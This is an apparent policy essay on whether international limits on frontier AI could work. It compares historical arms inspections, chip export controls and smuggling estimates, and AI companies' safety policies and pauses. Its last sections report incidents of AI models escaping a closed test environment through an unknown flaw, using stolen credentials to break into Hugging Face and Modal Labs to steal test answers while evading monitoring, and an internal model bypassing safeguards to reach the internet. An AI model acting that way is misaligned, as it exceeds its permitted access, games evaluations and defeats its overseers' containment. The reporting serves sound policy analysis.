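Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The United States invaded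 in 2003 and found no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections had been safe for the regime. That is probably too confident, since some American officials wanted a new government in Iraq whatever the inspectors found. But the case shows that a country without banned weapons may still refuse inspections.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force because its stocks of military supplies had fallen dangerously low. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, so the talks failed. Limits on battleships avoided this problem because they did not require inspections.

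In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but reveal more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

The negotiators solved this by limiting inspectors to one production plant on each side. The Americans also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had been hiding incompetence more than military strength, and a change of leadership may have helped them reach that view. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that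 political uncertainty at home, including a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Officials who dislike an agreement can also cite secrecy as an excuse to reject it. The British evidence is fairly strong on this point because it comes from private Cabinet papers, where ministers had less reason to pretend.

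The danger of inspecting an AI site depends on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them, as with many American data centres. Inspections are riskier in a closed country, or where the same chips serve the armed forces. The missile sensor of the 1980s is the best precedent for the AI monitoring equipment that engineers are now testing.

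### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most convincing on the supply side. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that few countries can build without help. Frontier training likewise depends on chips that come from a few suppliers and run in large, visible buildings. In both cases, inspectors can track a scarce physical input instead of searching for the finished product.

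How people use the technology is a bigger problem. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy, unlike AI, involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of governments that want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The enormous civilian value of AI chips makes this dilemma severe.

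AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate, which makes it closer to aircraft in the 1920s than to nuclear weapons. Governments never agreed to limit air forces because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman note that governments could have made cheating easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have been absurdly disruptive. Switching off large AI clusters is a milder version of the same solution. The Allies were able to supervise civil aviation in Germany after 1918, but only because Germany had lost the war and had little choice.

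Private companies also hold most frontier AI technology, whereas governments owned nearly all the early nuclear plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* warns that international organisations are often poorly suited to dealing with companies directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments can get round this by each requiring their own companies to open their plants to inspectors. However, governments did not consider what those companies were building decisive for national power.

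Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. If inspectors found an illegal missile, its owner could destroy it, as the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed thousands. Closing a data centre would not remove copies of an illegal model stored elsewhere, so inspectors would have to detect the training run before it ends.

The shortage of time is not entirely new. Rivals had years to react to new battleships, but nuclear inspectors already work to a one-month deadline for the most dangerous material. The inspectors have the advantage that a small country could not defeat a superpower with its first bomb, whereas nobody can be sure that a secret AI model would be equally limited.

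A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general capability, with countries competing over compute, chip factories and skilled people, and argues that China would gain by slowing others while it sped up. Papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also argue that traditional arms control suits AI poorly. These objections are strongest against copying a missile treaty directly. A limit on very large training runs does not require treating AI as a weapon, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require treating every plastics factory as an arsenal. But the warning about China applies to any limit that China could break undetected.

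War on the Rocks calls the arms control analogy "methodological, not strategic", which is a sensible way to use the history. Inspectors can learn from arms control what to look for and what they might give away by looking, but the history cannot establish that the United States and China both want to stop.

### Amodei's missile caps

The third step of Amodei's plan is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and he cites the missile treaties to argue that this is possible. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he writes that capping missiles "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent". He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement could work similarly, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He does not expect agreement on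 a speed limit to be easy, and ranks it as harder than agreeing to ban narrow uses such as biological weapons or to test models before release.

According to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026), Anthropic's CEO reminded an interviewer that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while thousands of missiles were pointed at each of them. The Cold War comparison supports him on this point, since deep hostility did not prevent an agreement in 1972 and need not prevent one now. The comparison also suits a speed limit better than a halt, because both sides would keep what they had.

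But missile caps were safe largely because extra missiles added little. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The victim could still destroy 100 cities. If the attacker cheated and built enough extra missiles to destroy 95%, the victim could still destroy 50, which is more than enough to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably strike back, and they see no obvious level at which this happens with AI.

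A small amount of cheating could therefore matter more. At the pace METR measured in November, six months of secret development would roughly triple the length of the tasks models can complete. Nobody knows whether this would bring a military advantage. A country that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a modest lead may be less dangerous than the comparison implies. A very large lead could threaten that deterrent if the leading country's AI could find or disable the weapons.

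Amodei's comparison also leaves out the treaty on missile defences. Capping missiles preserved each country's deterrent partly because neither could build a shield against the other's missiles. A limit on the speed of AI progress would not, by itself, stop one side from using its existing AI to build such a shield.

The 1972 agreements also came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military strength among the changes that might have made agreement possible in 1946. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to keep its lead and withhold chips from China while the two negotiate. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked his essay within days. Chinese officials may see the offer as closer to Baruch's plan than to the missile treaties.

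### The cases against the seven conditions

The table judges each limit by what happened while it was in force, or by its terms in the case of the Baruch Plan.

| Case | 1. Limits the danger | 2. Cheating seen in time | 3. Main rivals bound | 4. Rivals prefer restraint | 5. Credible, fast penalties | 6. Outsiders stay behind | 7. Support lasts, exit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, on paper | Only with access Stalin refused | No | No | On paper | Never tested | No |
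| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36 | Partly: more cruisers | Yes, without inspectors | Yes | Until the 1930s | Rivals could build too | Mostly | No: Japan left |
| Test ban, 1963– | Little: tests went underground | Yes | Partly | Yes, for tests in the air | Weak | No: France and China | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970– | Mostly | Mostly, but not in Iraq | Partly | Most members | Slow and uneven | No: three built bombs | Mostly: North Korea left |
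| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975– | Yes, on paper | No | Yes | Not the Soviet Union | No | Unclear | Survives, despite cheating |
| Missile agreements, 1972–2002 | Partly: more warheads | Yes, by satellite | Yes | For most of the period | Rivals could build too | Yes, at the time | For 30 years |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987–2019 | Yes, for one class | Yes at first, later slowly | Yes | Until Russia cheated | Slow | No: China | No |
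| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997– | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Most members | Slow and uneven | Mostly | Yes |

None of the limits met all seven conditions, and penalties were the most common weakness. Countries generally obeyed limits best when they had little wish to use the weapons or could do without them. If that pattern applies to AI, a government's own view of the danger will matter more than a treaty's penalties.

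The pattern in these eight cases may not apply to compute controls. Governments tend to sign the agreements they expect to find easy, so a list of signed treaties makes restraint look more natural than it is. Other cases might point the other way. A War on the Rocks article that looked at a wider range found that arms control is possible even in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. None of the eight was an agreement between the United States and China alone, which is one reason it is useful that Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation between those two countries. Even if each of the seven conditions were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 128 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them.

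## Chip export controls: the large-scale compute restriction already tried

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. These controls involve the same chips, suppliers and rivals as a cap on frontier training would, so they are more direct evidence about compute limits than the arms treaties are. Their effects are hard to measure, because Washington kept changing the rules and nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. They also restrict only China, leaving American companies free to train models of any size.

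### What the rules forbid

An exporter needs a licence to send a restricted chip to China. This applies even to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because its factories use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences, and until January 2026 it normally refused them for the best chips.

The rules identify chips mainly by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections.

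A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rule. It replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance per square millimetre, to stop companies getting round the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models. Navies had responded similarly to the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers.

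| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New tests of performance; Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licensing | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
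| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| November 2025 | Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. It came in the last days of the Biden administration and would have sorted countries into tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that it also controlled the parameters of closed AI models. Industry and American allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

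The reversal on the H200 matters more for China. The H200 has better memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, which is more than three times the 2022 limit. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, stayed off limits.

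As of December 2026, the newest rule concerns rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 39 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a large run over several of them. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion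 Rule.

### How many chips leaked

The most thorough estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China and roughly as much as the American company xAI owned at the time.

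Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, but many smugglers are never caught, and the estimate depends heavily on how many. If 150,000 of the listed chips reached China and investigators had detected a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch AI's median guess, the total would be 600,000. With the same 150,000 chips, the total would be under 200,000 if they had detected 80%, and 1.5 million if they had detected 10%.

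The second approach starts from the Chinese black market, where reporters have counted sellers and asked about their sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, give 117,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the estimate for all smuggled chips to about 143,000.

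The American think tank CNAS (2025) had reached almost the same median for 2024, 140,000 chips. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips. Malaysia is only one of several routes, so this figure is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands but cannot confirm it.

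Evidence since then suggests that detection rates were low. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays an allegation from unnamed sources that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips through a single network. Epoch AI had listed about 157,000 chips across all alleged diversions, though the two counts may overlap. In autumn 2026, banned B300 chips were also found in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

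### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

American prosecutors have brought some large cases, including one in March 2026 that charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They say that he and others sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Grunewald identifies the buyer as a firm in Bangkok and notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. A seller that compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply could have spotted the mismatch.

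Another case, Operation Gatekeeper, became public on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The controversy over the sales overshadowed the arrests (The Wire China, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long insisted there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. He said Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

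Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed later that year, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it has since said it located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

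Huang's admission confirms that chips are being smuggled, which few researchers still doubted, but he gave no figure for how many. The admission is useful mainly as evidence about sellers, because Nvidia was the company best placed to notice unusual orders, and it denied the problem for years while it had a strong commercial reason not to look.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can train on restricted chips without smuggling them. Until November 2026, they could generally rent these chips legally in another country, provided the owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. According to a news report summarised by OODA Loop, some engineers flew to data centres abroad with suitcases full of hard drives, partly because smuggling had become harder.

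Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Any count of a country's compute therefore has to include chips outside its borders, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. A treaty that registered chips only by the country they are in would miss much of the compute Chinese developers use.

The new rule may close much of this route, but it depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents according to which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a determined buyer can get access to banned chips through several companies with no obvious connection to AI.

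### What China can make for itself

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910-series chips in 2025, while American officials thought it could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips. Even the higher figure is below Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also considered the domestic supply too defect-prone and too scattered among developers for frontier training. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, links a delay in DeepSeek's training to Huawei's chips.

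China's chip output is growing. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips.) But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to produce, so wafer counts alone probably overstate how many useful chips it can make.

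Chinese developers have been open about the shortage. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2023 that his company had always wanted "as much computational power as possible". In 2024 he said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money. He had bought thousands of chips before the controls began, which is one reason they took time to affect him.

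Buyers' behaviour is better evidence than their statements, since a founder may have reasons to complain. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Companies would not pay that much for hardware without a warranty if Huawei's chips worked as well.

### Sellers push back

Nvidia has gained a great deal from looser rules. It sold China almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. The January 2026 easing followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October.

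The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States, which gives it another reason to keep approving sales. If the tariff applied to the full price, that quarter's sales would have brought in about $600 million.

The dispute over location checks follows the same pattern. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they had been diverted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

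The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip itself. A smuggler who knew roughly when an inspector was coming could bring the chips back for the day. The bill would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

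### Did the controls work?

Supporters say the controls preserved an American lead, while critics say that restricted chips still reached China and that the controls pushed it to build its own chip industry sooner. Both could be right, because a shortage can slow developers now and still give them a reason to fund alternatives that become useful later.

Export controls did limit China's supply of computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 8.5% of the world's stock, and would have had about 5.5% without smuggling. These shares exclude rented chips, but they are small for the world's second-largest economy.

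Smuggling added about 55% to the compute that China had obtained legally or made itself. If training efficiency triples every year, the extra compute was worth almost five months of efficiency gains, compared with an American lead of about seven months. This overstates the effect of smuggling, because many of the smuggled chips are scattered among small buyers or serve customers instead of training models. Still, it suggests that stricter enforcement could have made a noticeable difference.

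It is harder to tell how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. The best-known evidence is market share. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies held 41% of their home market for AI servers in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. The source of these figures is unclear. Even if they are right, they don't show that the controls sped up chipmaking, because Chinese companies would have gained share anyway once Nvidia could not legally sell its best products.

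The events of 2026 better test whether American restrictions were the main thing driving China towards its own chips. If they were, Chinese authorities should have welcomed the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that the United States approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips, out of 3.4 million requested. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips they were allowed to buy.

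By 2026, China's government was limiting imports of this chip more than America's was. Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency no longer depended on the controls, and it had set national targets for chipmaking as early as 2015. But the controls may well have convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers, and a few months of looser rules would hardly change their minds. The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers is stronger than the evidence that they sped up Chinese chipmaking. The critics' case would be stronger if a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on domestic chips, or if the price that smugglers can charge collapsed.

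### What this means for a binding limit

The export controls show that a country that dominates a supply chain can restrict a rival without its consent. This is much less risky for a government than limiting its own companies. A lasting limit needs an agreement that binds the main rivals, and the controls are no evidence that one is possible. Washington came closest to self-restraint when it was willing to give up Nvidia's sales, but it repeatedly went back on that.

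Enforcement also depends on the countries that chips pass through. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had little reason to police American rules, and Washington took four years to require licences for most sales there. China's conduct towards the H200 is more encouraging. By keeping 600,000 legal chips waiting in Hong Kong, the government has shown that it has considerable power over what its companies import. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so smugglers have faced enforcement mainly from outside. Companies would probably evade a limit much less if Beijing wanted it than if Beijing opposed it.

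Penalties have been too slow. Prosecutors say that $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they announced charges about ten months later, in March 2026. By then a cheat could have built a data centre and trained a model. The penalties also fell mostly on middlemen rather than on the Chinese developers who used the chips, some of whom became approved customers. The House committee notes that licences went to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

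Outsiders could still train at the frontier under a chip embargo enforced no better than this one. The chips in the median smuggling estimate could complete about 22 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in parallel in 100 days. A treaty that relied on an embargo to hold back non-members would need a much tighter one, though a small country would find it harder than China to assemble the money, engineers and electricity.

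### Leverage or obstacle

Supporters of a deal hope Washington could offer China chips in return for restraint. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement works this way, and the trade pressure that Goldstein and Salib propose would add a threat to the offer. China's chip shortage gives both ideas some force. But Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests older chips are no longer much of a reward. Access to Blackwell chips would be worth more, but that value will fall as Chinese production improves, so Washington's leverage is probably greatest now.

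Washington has been using access to chips as leverage for other goals. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked Nvidia's sales with China's supply of materials. Concessions made for trade reasons cannot also be exchanged for a limit on AI. The repeated policy reversals also weaken any future offer, because Chinese officials would have to believe that a promise of chips would outlast the next change of policy.

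The controls also make China suspicious of the people proposing limits. When the November rule came out, the chairman of the House committee on China said it would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott said at the hearing on 3 December that the race would have a winner and that losing it was "not an option" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A Chinese official who reads these statements has good reason to expect that Washington would also use a compute treaty to protect its lead.

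Smuggled chips would also complicate a compute treaty, which would begin with each country declaring its chips. Chinese owners of smuggled chips have strong reasons to hide them, because declaring them could expose suppliers to prosecution and end the supply of spare parts. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but American politicians who have spent years denouncing smugglers would find that hard to accept. Without an amnesty, the initial register would omit perhaps a third of China's compute.

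## What AI companies did with their own safety limits as rivals advanced

The export controls restrict a rival, but since 2023 AI companies have also promised to restrict themselves. Whether they kept, changed or dropped those promises is direct evidence of how well a limit holds when competitors are not bound by it.

### Safety policies with an exit for competition

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for dangerous capabilities. Each company tests new models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and has promised to strengthen its safeguards before going further if a model crosses a set threshold. Later versions of the policies made this promise depend partly on what rivals do.

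| Company | Original promise | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training whenever it outran the required safety measures, except in an extreme emergency | October 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: will delay alone only while it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" risk, counting safeguards | April 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
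| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put work on hold, or add other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready | February 2025: may make its safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Anthropic argued in 2024 that if a rival had already created a danger, its own model would add little to it. It promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind argued that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant developers took them.

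This reasoning is sound for one company but dangerous when several rely on it. Suppose a careless release creates a 5% chance of disaster, and five other companies each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the five could truthfully call its contribution small, but together they would double the risk to 10%.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy was the largest retreat. The company had promised to pause development whenever its safety measures fell behind. Under the revision, it would delay development unilaterally only if it was well ahead of competitors, and only until it had used up that lead or had a strong case that the risk was under control. Kaplan told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors kept racing ahead. The revision also introduced regular public risk reports, which gave outsiders more to check.

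### The Hugging Face incident

Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its framework for US law, the company argued that requiring developers to publish their safety practices was no longer enough.

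On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an incident that made this question urgent. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research system, in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. With stolen credentials and further exploits, they then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. They also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs.

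Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore failed, as had its containment. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research system and restricted access to it. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

### The July letter

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asks only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories have said they want only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

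The letter gave competitive pressure as the reason for not acting alone. Experts cited by Nolan said the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

The 1,224 signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Mowshowitz noticed one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI. He also reproduces a count of signatures from the first day, set against the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

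| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

Senior researchers signed at a higher rate than staff overall. The letter is good evidence that many of the people best placed to judge were worried, but little evidence of what the other 96% of staff thought, some of whom may never have seen it.

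Critics attacked it from both sides. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling", arguing that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed more hostile complaints, including regulatory capture and naivety about China. It also noted that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. They could do so if they all acted together, but no single company could stop the others.

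### OpenAI's pauses

On 2 August, OpenAI announced its next model, Astra, along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Within a week, it paused part of the project and delayed the wider release because Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself (The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)).

On 18 August, OpenAI explained itself in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra could do so, but could no longer rule it out.

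OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Altman wrote that the industry would eventually need common safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone until they existed. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

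Despite the slowdown, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at most 24 days after the August announcement. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the model was already out and in such demand that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save computing power. A pause in training may free chips for paying customers, so OpenAI may have given up less by slowing down than it seemed.

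OpenAI paused again in September. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models, and later said this had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

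These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, even in a close race. But each pause followed one of OpenAI's own security failures, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits or government intervention. OpenAI therefore had strong selfish reasons to stop. It might not have such reasons if the danger fell mainly on other people or lay further in the future.

OpenAI also still decided for itself when to resume. It had pledged to halt development at the Critical level until it could build better controls, but in August it was rewriting the policy containing this pledge. On 6 November, 第一财经 reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber with a Critical cybersecurity rating. The launch was consistent with the pledge if OpenAI's controls had become good enough. A binding mandate would have given the decision to resume to someone outside the company.

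### The calls of September and the White House accord

On 11 September, reports said Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). By 12 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning about the danger to humanity.

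Amodei and Altman differed about how much they could do without the government. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult, since competitors who agree to limit what they make may break antitrust law. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before improving safety. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman also insisted pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

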